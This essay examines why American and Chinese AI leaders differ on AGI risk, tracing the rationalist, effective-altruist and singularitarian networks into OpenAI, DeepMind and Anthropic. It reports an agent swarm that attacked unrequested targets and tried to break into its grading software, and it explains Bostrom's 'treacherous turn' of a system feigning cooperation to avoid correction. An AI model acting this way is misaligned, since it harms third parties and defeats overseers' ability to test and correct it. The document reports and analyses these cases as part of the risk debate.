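# Why Chinese and American Tech Leaders Differ on AGI Risk: Networks, Books and Engineering Culture

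## What has to be explained: the beliefs, the speech and the three networks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds them. Leading companies in both the United States and China pursue AGI, but the people who run them talk about it differently. Several of the best-known American executives warn in public that the systems they are building could cause a catastrophe. Some of their researchers go further and warn of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The heads of the Chinese labs name AGI as their goal but rarely give such warnings.

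One explanation is that the American labs inherited ideas that barely reached the Chinese ones. Those ideas came from rationalists, effective altruists and singularitarians, three overlapping networks rooted in America and Britain, who were writing about superhuman machines long before useful chatbots existed. A rival explanation is that the two elites believe much the same things but differ in what they are willing to say. "Elite" here means founders, chief executives and leading researchers at AI labs. Chinese officials, state media and academic advisers affect what those people can say, but an official's opinion is poor evidence of what a founder believes.

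### Statements from 2025 and 2026

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has given the fullest version of the American warning. In January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote of a "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would do civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI now does a growing share of the work of building the next AI, a loop called recursive self-improvement, which he thought could outrun developers' ability to understand and control the result. His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including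 the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the software that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over the entire internet.

His remedy has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as anyone can verify their compliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement instead.

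Sam Altman of OpenAI took Amodei's side at once. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he said, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk also backed the proposal, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. AP's *Zuckerberg says AI companies should set their own pace on safety* reports his argument that each company should decide on its own precautions, since it would face liability if its systems caused harm. He gave the example of Meta's Muse model, which the company had held back "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking any rival to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He also urged labs to put most of their computing power into products for people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. So he accepts that a badly behaved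 system can do harm, but he treats the harm as a defect that customers and courts will punish, whereas Amodei describes a technology escaping its makers' control. American tech leaders disagree among themselves, and any explanation has to cover Zuckerberg as well as Amodei.

The most revealing document on the Chinese side is a transcript of a closed-door meeting that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, held with investors in May 2026, which leaked online in July. Two reporters at the business newspaper 每日经济新闻 confirmed its authenticity with institutions that had invested in the company (李 and 温, 2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on "the main line" of AGI. He described its consumer and business products as by-products, and he left out 3D and video generation because he saw little connection between them and intelligence. *DeepSeek founder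 Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) likewise describes Liang as putting an ultimate goal ahead of short-term gains.

Liang pictures the way to AGI as a staircase. Last year's step was chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons in stages before it answers, and this year's is agents. Next comes continual learning, the ability to accumulate experience as people do, without being given the whole context again for every task. 金融界's *梁文锋4小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of the transcript, reports that he then expects a phase of gradual breakthroughs in which models take over more human work and help to develop their own successors, with robots coming later. Amodei wants to slow down this loop of AI speeding up AI research, while Liang presents it as progress in the reported passage. That doesn't establish that he sees no danger in it, because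 he was talking to current and potential investors, and business journalists then cut the 34,000-character transcript down to the parts about strategy, pricing and the technical route.

The other three founders have been just as plain about the goal. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years" in a remark the newsletter ChinaTalk quoted in early 2025. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University computer scientist and co-founder of Zhipu AI, told his staff in a July 2026 letter that the company would spend two years on frontier research and would not chase quick money from applications. *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI over* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the letter describes AGI as AI that captures "the aggregation of all human intelligence". That same month Yan Junjie of MiniMax, who had earlier compared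 the road to AGI to the Long March, promised to forgo his salary until his company reached it.

Zhipu has since gone beyond declarations. In September 2026, on the same weekend as Amodei's essay, it announced that it was raising about HK$39 billion, about 60 per cent of it for the next generation of its GLM models, a "fully self-training" system and the computing power behind them. 吕 (2026) explains in *港股大模型双雄大跌，新融资与海外巨头"减速"信号冲击* that "fully self-training" means each generation trains in environments that the previous one built, which the company describes as a closed loop of recursive self-improvement. Tang had told an earnings meeting that the core difficulty was whether a model can judge for itself when to stop training and when to correct its own mistakes. He presented this as a research problem, though a reader of Amodei would also recognise it as a control problem.

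None of the Chinese replies to the American proposal that the press reported between September and early December 2026 came from these four founders. State media and officials answered first. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, called the proposal "self-serving" in an editorial of 14 September, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman spoke of "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. Scientific advisers followed at a forum in Hong Kong in December, in remarks that The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down Frontier* relays from the South China Morning Post. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. Gong Ke, who runs an institute for AI strategy, added that evidence and market forces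 should set the pace, not powerful figures with vested interests. But both men also acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. Gao would restrict systems that could rewrite their own goals, and Gong wanted companies to report incidents by law. China's standards body had also published a safety framework on 14 September that mentions a tendency towards recursive self-improvement and calls for vigilance in case the technology moves beyond human control. An outright ban on the subject can therefore hardly explain why the founders say so little, though a company may still find it unwise to repeat what a standards body can publish.

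Liu Shengyu, a machine-learning systems engineer at DeepSeek, came closest to replying from inside a lab, in a long essay he posted on WeChat on the day of the China Daily editorial. He argued that if he slowed down alone, other companies' models would keep improving and crush him without mercy, so he had no choice but to join a brutal arms race. A day later he said the essay was his own opinion, not DeepSeek's position, as 김 reported in *'AI 속도조절론' 공개 반박한 중국* for the South Korean broadcaster SBS. Chinese developers meanwhile kept up their pace, releasing 16 models in a single month, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*.

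### What 通用人工智能 means

Translation might explain part of the contrast. In the English phrase, "general" describes "intelligence", so the term means a general intelligence that is artificial. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, puts the adjective 通用 in front of the ordinary word for AI, and 通用 also means "general-purpose" or "for common use". A speaker can use the term for a machine with a mind as broad as a person's, or for software that does several jobs.

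The best-known example of the difficulty comes from the Politburo of the Communist Party, which called for the development of 通用人工智能 in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. According to ChinaTalk, it was the first time China's top leaders had used the term. English readers took it to mean AGI. But the party press often explains such announcements, and a couple of months later an article in People's Daily referred back to the meeting and contrasted "specialized AI" with 通用人工智能, by which it meant systems that can handle many tasks. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then listed the term in a funding round next to the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects aimed at data centres of 1,024 graphics chips, too few for anyone planning to match the human mind. The leaders may still have meant human-level AI, since everyone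 in the field was talking about it in early 2023 and their advisers can hardly have missed that. In February 2025 Gao Wen wrote in People's Daily of a transition from "weak AI" to "strong AI", which sounds like the more ambitious sense.

The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan of March 2026 has not removed the doubt. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* highlights the plan's target for "embodied AI", meaning robots, self-driving cars and similar hardware, alongside a state programme for spreading AI through factories, schools and hospitals. These priorities fit the general-purpose reading but do not prove it, since a government can want both robots on the assembly line and human-level AI.

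William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think that Western observers exaggerate the importance of the question. In an interview with Mercy Kuo for The Diplomat, they said their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found "AGI" and 通用人工智能 interchangeable; Chinese writers often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term. The terms also have a common origin. Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher who later spent years in China, popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, while his colleague Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 for the same idea. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because he thought people would misread the acronym "GAI".

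The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because technical writers can use the terms as synonyms while party editors use the Chinese one loosely. It is safer to interpret the term by what a speaker expects the technology to do. Liang and Tang clearly mean more than general-purpose software. Liang expects models that help to invent their successors, and Tang's "aggregation of all human intelligence" is nearer to ASI than to AGI. The Politburo's phrase includes no such detail. Even companies use the term somewhat loosely. According to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, there is often no shared definition within a single firm, and Zhu Song-Chun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, believes that most company people who talk about AGI use the term to raise money.

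### Nearness, danger and speech

People in this debate often conflate believing that AGI is near, believing that it is dangerous, and saying either one in public. The first two are separate beliefs. ChinaTalk defines an "AGI-pilled" person as someone who thinks that AI surpassing people in essentially every kind of thinking will probably arrive within years rather than decades. An enthusiast with no fear of AGI can meet this definition. A person can also doubt that AGI is near and still fear it. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, has said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI, but this doesn't show what he thinks AGI would do. "AGI risk belief" is the belief that AGI or ASI could cause a catastrophe, at whatever date. The four Chinese founders have declared AGI as a goal, which suggests some confidence that it is attainable but doesn't show whether they hold this risk belief.

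Tech leaders also fear different catastrophes. Amodei fears that people could lose control of AI. He also fears that China might get ahead in it, which he thinks could put the world in "grave danger". Liu Shengyu reverses this second fear in his essay, where he foresees a dystopia in which a handful of companies control most of the world's resources and everyone else has only weak AI. He wrote, admitting some exaggeration, that Anthropic getting AGI first would be like Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies; NDTV's *Like Hitler Getting Nuclear Bomb* reported the comparison to readers abroad. Both men believe that AGI could be terrible in the wrong hands, but they disagree about whose hands those are. A survey question about whether AI is "dangerous" would not distinguish between them. The fear of losing control seems scarce in China's labs, and it is the fear that the networks described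 below have written about most.

Executives' public statements can overstate or understate their fear of AI. American executives are usually suspected of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, claimed that many executives instead tone down their fear for the press and admit it in private. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Coxon had just resigned in protest, and his account is one man's report of private conversations. If it is even roughly right, though, public statements understate American fear, and a Chinese founder's silence is no more reliable as evidence of what he thinks. A Chinese chief executive can at least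 raise the subject, since Eddie Wu of Alibaba has spoken openly about superintelligence.

Views about slowing down are separate from beliefs about risk. Amodei couples his proposal with tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, as The Indian Express notes, so a Chinese executive could share all his fears and still reject the plan.

### Rationalists, effective altruists and singularitarians

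The rationalist community formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist of AI. In 2006 he began posting essays on a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2009 he founded the forum LessWrong, which became the community's home. Rationalists hold that human reasoning goes wrong in predictable ways and that people can learn to reason better, above all by treating beliefs as probabilities and revising them as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky applied the same habits to thinking about machines. He argued that an extremely intelligent system could have almost any goal, because skill at achieving goals doesn't determine what those goals are. Whatever its goal, gathering resources and avoiding being switched off would help the system achieve it. Since nobody knows how to write human values into such a system, he concluded that building one would probably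 lead to disaster, even without malice.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Two of its early organizations were founded in the late 2000s. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked in finance, founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, and the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income, in 2009. Effective altruists compare causes by how much good a given sum does, and they believe a stranger's life matters just as much if the stranger lives far away. Much of their money goes to malaria nets and similar work. Part of the movement extends this reasoning to people not yet born. On this view, if humanity could last for millions of years, even a small cut in the chance of extinction is worth an enormous number of lives, so preventing extinction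 can be as good a use of donations as any other cause. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from badly aligned AI at about one in ten over the next century, higher than for any other cause he considered.

Singularitarians expect self-improving machine intelligence to transform or end the human era, and they organise around that belief. They have no single founder. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave the idea its modern name in a 1993 essay on the coming "technological singularity". The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he predicted the singularity for 2045. Kurzweil looks forward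 to it, but Vinge was much less sure that people would survive.

The memberships overlap heavily. Yudkowsky was a singularitarian before there were any rationalists. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to hasten the singularity, and only later concluded that it would probably kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the case for concern at length, belongs to the history of all three networks. But singularitarians are united by a forecast, rationalists by a discipline of reasoning, and effective altruists by a moral aim. A student who reads only Kurzweil may come away convinced that AGI is near and happy about it, whereas one who reads Yudkowsky or Bostrom meets an argument that it is dangerous. A person's likely beliefs about AGI therefore depend on which network they encountered.

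### What a lineage explanation has to show

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities that rationalists are fond of, suggests one reason old books and forums could matter even though everyone can see the same machines. A person's odds on a claim after seeing evidence equal their earlier odds multiplied by a factor for how strongly the evidence favours the claim. In an invented example, one executive thought catastrophe 10 per cent likely before the Hugging Face attack and another thought it 0.1 per cent likely. Both judge such an attack five times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. The first should now put the chance of catastrophe at about 36 per cent and the second at about 0.5 per cent. Although they interpret the attack the same way, only the first has reason to write an essay about it. According to the lineage explanation, the higher starting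 estimate came from the American networks.

Showing that they did so takes four tests.

1. Exposure differs between the countries. Exposure means documented contact with these circles through reading, meetings, funding, employment or friendship. If Chinese founders turn out to have had as much of it as American ones, the explanation fails at once.

2. Exposure came before belief. Otherwise the network may only have gathered people who were already worried, which is selection and not influence. Amodei's account of himself mentions no network. He joined the field in 2014 because of its promise for medicine, he writes, soon saw that it would bring serious risks as well, and by 2016 was doing research on them. He also reports that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company for its responsible practices. That is selection at work in hiring, whatever first persuaded the founders.

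3. Belief follows exposure within each country. Two countries differ in a thousand ways, so a comparison between them can support almost any theory. The stronger evidence is inside each one: Americans with little contact should worry less than their colleagues, and Chinese researchers with a lot of it should worry more than theirs.

4. Rival causes do not account for the pattern. Training in engineering, fear of political trouble and the need to please investors could each make a Chinese founder sound calm. Distance from the frontier could too. The alarming events of 2026 took place inside American labs, whose staff could watch their own agents misbehave, and people in Beijing and Hangzhou read about them afterwards.

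## How the three networks reached the American labs

The chain from these networks to the American labs starts with a mailing list whose members called themselves Extropians. In the early 1990s they formed the first organised movement of transhumanists, people who want technology to push human abilities and lifespans far beyond present limits. They argued by email about life extension, copying minds into computers, and machines cleverer than their makers. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel all took part in the movement, as the philosopher Émile Torres recounts in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. This proves that they were acquainted, but not that they feared superhuman machines, which Extropians mostly looked forward to, as Yudkowsky did at first.

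He changed his mind while working at the Singularity Institute. The journalist Keach Hagey (2025), in an extract from her biography of Altman, describes the institute's turn to "friendly AI", the problem of building a machine whose goals stay good for people even as it redesigns itself. The institute was tiny, but Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave it money, and from 2006 it held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. AGI had almost no standing in universities then, and the Summit was one of the few places where people who wanted to build it could meet potential funders.

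### DeepMind's founders and funders

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, spoke at the 2010 Summit about neuroscience as a route to AGI, a talk still listed in DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis*. He and two colleagues in Britain, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, were looking for money to start a company. All three had a connection to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to Thiel, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times account based on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs. Hassabis had spent a year preparing to open the conversation with chess, which he knew Thiel loved. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million and became DeepMind's first major investors.

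The introduction and the cheque are well documented, but the origin of the founders' beliefs is harder to establish. Legg has said in interviews that a book by Kurzweil, a singularitarian, persuaded him around 2001 that human-level AI would probably arrive within a few decades. In 2011 he told LessWrong's readers that AI was his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen, but he has been less explicit about where that worry came from. Hagey credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders, which could mean inspiring him to build AGI, to worry about it, or both.

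Jaan Tallinn's case is clearer, because he attributes his belief to the network himself and the exposure came first. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype, has often said that he read Yudkowsky's essays around 2009, sought him out, and came away convinced that advanced AI could end humanity. But his part in DeepMind was smaller than many retellings suggest. He was an investor who could watch the work closely but didn't control it. According to a comment under *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, evidently by Tallinn, his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

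Musk picked up the idea from Hassabis over lunch at SpaceX, about two years after DeepMind's founding. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars so that people could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow them there. Musk "hadn't thought about that particular danger", Metz and colleagues write, and he soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. The story depends on people's memories of a conversation a decade earlier, but in it Musk worries and invests only after hearing the argument, as we would expect if Hassabis influenced him.

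In July 2015, at a birthday party in the Napa Valley, Musk made much the same argument to Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, who rejected it. Page expected people to merge with intelligent machines and many kinds of intelligence to compete, with the best winning. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Page knew singularitarian ideas well and had personally hired Kurzweil at Google, so people exposed to that network could evidently reach either conclusion.

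By then Page's company, Google, owned DeepMind. Hassabis and his partners had told bidders that nobody could use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists must oversee any AGI. Google accepted. Zuckerberg offered more money but refused the conditions, which fits his view in 2026 that a company should decide on its own precautions. The founders gave up the larger offer to keep the conditions, so they took their concern about AGI seriously. But the board proved weak. It first met in August 2015 at SpaceX, and Musk, who no longer had any say over DeepMind, came away unhappy.

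### Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and its readers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took arguments that had circulated on mailing lists and blogs and gave them the form of an academic book. Its author ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The book starts from the same two claims about machines' goals that Yudkowsky had made. Bostrom adds an analysis of how fast an intelligent system might improve, which comes down to one fraction:

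dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence. O, which Bostrom calls optimization power, is the skilled effort going into improving it, and R, recalcitrance, is how hard each further improvement is. While people do the research, O grows slowly. Once the system does most of the research, O depends on I. If O = cI, where c is a constant, and R is also constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If improvements instead get easier as the system gets more intelligent, say R = k/I, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c/k)I², and I goes to infinity in a finite time. No real machine could do that, but the equation helps identify where people disagree. A sceptic can answer that the easy improvements run out, so R climbs steeply and growth stays slow. Amodei's proposed speed limit concerns the stage at which O begins to depend on I.

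Speed matters to Bostrom because he thinks people may get no second try. A weak system with bad goals would cooperate to avoid being corrected or turned off. It would stop cooperating only when it was strong enough to win, a change he calls the "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of good goals, and a long run of successes with weak systems could make developers careless just as the systems become dangerous. Plain instructions would not help much either, because a superintelligence asked to make people smile might take the request literally and paralyse their faces into grins. Bostrom doubts that anyone could contain a much cleverer machine for long, so he concludes that researchers must learn how to give it the right goals before it exists.

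Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. His lunch with Hassabis came earlier, so the book can at most have strengthened his worry. He was still promoting Bostrom's work in 2022, when he shared one of Bostrom's papers and called it probably the most important ever written. He also described a book by MacAskill as "a close match for my philosophy". Torres quotes both remarks in Truthdig.

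Altman's case is the best documented. In February 2015, while running the start-up incubator Y Combinator, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he praised Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second post he called for regulation and thanked the people who had read his drafts, among them contacts in two of the networks. The readers included Karnofsky of GiveWell, Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running Yudkowsky's institute, and Amodei, who then worked at the Californian lab of the Chinese company Baidu.

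Altman's interest in AGI predated Bostrom's book. Summarising Hagey's account, the blogger McGill (2025) reports in *How Thiel, Altman, and Yudkowsky Scripted a Self-Fulfilling Intelligence* that Altman had already described AGI in 2014 as the most underappreciated technological shift. Hagey adds that Altman's conversations with Thiel about DeepMind's progress helped to produce the idea of OpenAI. Altman therefore seems to have been enthusiastic about AGI first, and to have warned about it publicly after reading Bostrom and meeting people from the networks. We would expect this order if they influenced him, though watching DeepMind succeed could also have alarmed him.

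People can also praise a book to fit in. Greer's *The Silicon Valley Canon* reproduces the entrepreneur Patrick Collison's list of influential Silicon Valley reading, which includes *Superintelligence* and LessWrong. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *Silicon Valley is an aristocratic culture*, suspects that some ambitious people only want to seem well-read, because familiarity with such books helps them impress funders and get into Y Combinator. This concern applies less to Altman in 2015 than to most, because he ran Y Combinator and applicants were trying to impress him.

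### OpenAI's founding emails

OpenAI's founders also discussed these fears in private emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company and OpenAI's replies to it. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. In June he proposed a lab that would create the first general AI, use it to empower individuals, and make safety a first-class requirement. For its five-member governing board he suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who was becoming the largest donor in effective altruism. Musk agreed. Metz and colleagues describe a dinner a few weeks after Musk's quarrel with Page as the start of OpenAI, but the plan was already at least two months old by then.

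In January 2016, OpenAI's founders discussed an essay from the rationalist community that somebody had sent to Musk. In it, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked whether it was wise for OpenAI to publish everything it learned. He had posted it on his blog Slate Star Codex, which many rationalists read. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, restated Alexander's worry that if progress came in a sudden leap, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help whoever cared least about safety. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to its goal, although openness was useful for recruiting in the meantime, and Musk agreed.

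These emails are good evidence against the suspicion that American executives invented the danger to advertise their products, because OpenAI had no product at the time. They are weaker evidence that concern about the danger was the founders' main motive. The emails are also full of rivalry with Google, and Sutskever's conclusion was convenient for a company that might later want to keep its work secret.

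In a Twitter post of February 2023, Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find money and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He was partly teasing, since he also said that Yudkowsky might have done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, which Yudkowsky strongly opposed. Read literally, the post credits Yudkowsky with Altman's interest in AGI but not with his fear of it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly says that a "doomer" canon inspired Altman to found OpenAI. A person who believes that AGI is coming, and that the first one may decide everybody's future, has a reason to want to build it before someone less careful does. DeepMind's founders also thought that understanding the risks put them in the best position to protect the world.

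### The 2017 grant and the board of 2023

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, the foundation through which Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna gave away much of their fortune, awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years. Karnofsky, who led the foundation, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. The foundation disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. This link is among the best documented in this history, but it came too late to explain the founders' beliefs, since Musk and Altman had issued their warnings at least two years before. Open Philanthropy chose a lab whose leaders already talked about the risk and hoped to influence how they behaved afterwards.

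Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. She was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. Another, Tasha McCauley, had served on the British board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The other two, Sutskever and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, held no such posts. Much of the press called the dismissal an effective-altruist coup. Metz and colleagues report that the directors no longer trusted Altman to build AI that would benefit humanity, and Toner later complained that he had repeatedly kept information from them. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI also blamed a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety as a cause.

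Altman was back within five days, after investors put pressure on the board and nearly the whole staff threatened to leave with him. People from the EA network had evidently gained formal power over a leading lab, but they couldn't use it against its employees. Thiel, however, thought the network strongly influenced those same employees. According to McGill's summary of Hagey, he warned Altman in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe this stuff". Both can be true, since an employee may think AGI is dangerous and still want Altman in charge of it. Thiel's own case shows that funding proves little about belief. He funded Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind's start, and he now says that the Antichrist would probably present himself as an effective altruist. *EA as Antichrist* tries to explain this remark to members of the movement.

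### Anthropic and effective altruism

Anthropic has the closest ties to EA of the three labs. Amodei and several colleagues at OpenAI disliked where OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was taking the company. According to Metz and colleagues, they asked the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. In 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic, intending to build AI under the tight controls that effective altruists recommended.

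Anthropic's first money came from the same circles. Tallinn led an investment round of $124 million in 2021, which Moskovitz joined. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the movement's most famous donor, led a second round of $580 million. He had gone into finance after a conversation with MacAskill, to earn money to give away. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Amazon and Google then committed $6 billion between them, far more than effective altruists had supplied. People who feared AGI were unusually willing to fund Anthropic when it had nothing to sell, though founders do not necessarily share their investors' beliefs.

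Since the collapse of FTX, Anthropic's leaders have distanced themselves from the effective altruist label. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Wired in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. A critic on the movement's own forum found this hard to accept. Amodei had married Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, and her brother Dario had been among the first few dozen people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Dario mentions no network in his account of how he came to worry about AI, but he had joined this one before he entered the field, when its members talked mostly about charity for the poor.

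He is also impatient with the most pessimistic people in the networks. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he said that being called a doomer made him angry, and recalled that his father had died of a disease a few years before a far better treatment arrived. In his January 2026 essay, he complained that some earlier warnings had sounded like religion or science fiction. He also rejected the claim that training will almost inevitably produce a power-seeking machine, arguing that real models are messier than the single-minded agents in the theory, though he accepted that some could turn out dangerous. He wrote in the same essay that all of Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

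Disowning the name is weak evidence of where a person's ideas came from, because Bankman-Fried made it an embarrassment and the company's political opponents use it as an accusation. Amodei's disagreement over theory is more informative. He accepts part of the networks' central argument and says which premise he thinks is wrong, which people who have merely absorbed a belief from their friends don't usually do. But he was answering a question that rationalists had posed, partly in their terms, and exposure to their ideas may have influenced which questions he considers even where it didn't determine his conclusions.

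### How the community sustains itself

Besides their founders, the labs had to recruit thousands of researchers. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how people who worry about advanced AI develop and maintain an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It analyses four areas of the community's work: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

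Ahmed and colleagues conclude that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Someone who reads a forum can find a career adviser there, who may suggest a research topic, and forum members then discuss the research. Members use forecasts to judge how urgent the problem is. Prizes pay newcomers to work on questions that insiders have selected. In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own estimates of the risk from AI. Such funding expanded the community quickly, and Ahmed and colleagues found that the community was still thriving after the fund had disappeared. By then, its members had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, these researchers escaped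 academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

Ahmed and colleagues describe a hypothetical American computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, starts visiting the forums, decides to work on the risks of AI and ends up building language models at a company. They say that real people have followed much the same path. It involves both selection and influence, since the student joined because she already cared about the ethics of technology, and the reading then focused that concern on AI. Researchers can trace this path by studying forums and prizes, but to learn how many people change their minds along it, they would have to question students before they joined and again some years later.

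Ahmed and colleagues explain how a belief can persist and spread once a community holds it, but they leave open whether the belief is true. Their findings affect how much weight expert agreement deserves. If a hundred researchers each put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent after reading the same books and forums, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had reached the figure separately.

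### The TESCREAL thesis and its critics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in algorithms, and Torres, a former member of the longtermist movement, make a much broader claim about ancestry. Their paper appeared in 2024 in the same special issue of the journal First Monday as the study by Ahmed and colleagues. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the issue's editors argued that shaping how people talk about the AI industry is itself a form of power. Their acronym "TESCREAL", used by Gebru and Torres, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to spread intelligence through space and re-engineer the universe. Longtermists hold that our effect on the far future is among the most important considerations in ethics.

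Gebru and Torres argue that these seven form one movement that has changed its name over the decades. Torres explains in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the acronym began as a convenience, because whenever the two wrote about Bostrom they had to add that he was a transhumanist, had been an Extropian, expected the singularity, worked closely with rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped to found longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the movement back to twentieth-century eugenics through figures such as the biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who presided over the British Eugenics Society. They also believe that it explains the race to AGI. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, presents their paper as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google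 want profits, but considers the ideology no less essential to the race.

Gebru's recollections support part of this. More than ten years before the Truthdig event, she says, someone told her about an effective altruism conference where Thiel had named AI as the most important thing to work on. The argument was that so many people might live in the future that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence outweighed everything else. She found it ridiculous. Many AI researchers laughed at Musk's warnings in those years, and she could avoid the people who took them seriously. Later she no longer could, because they had become leading funders and had put hundreds of millions of dollars into Anthropic. She has no sympathy for the networks, so her testimony that they moved from the fringe to the centre of the field carries some weight.

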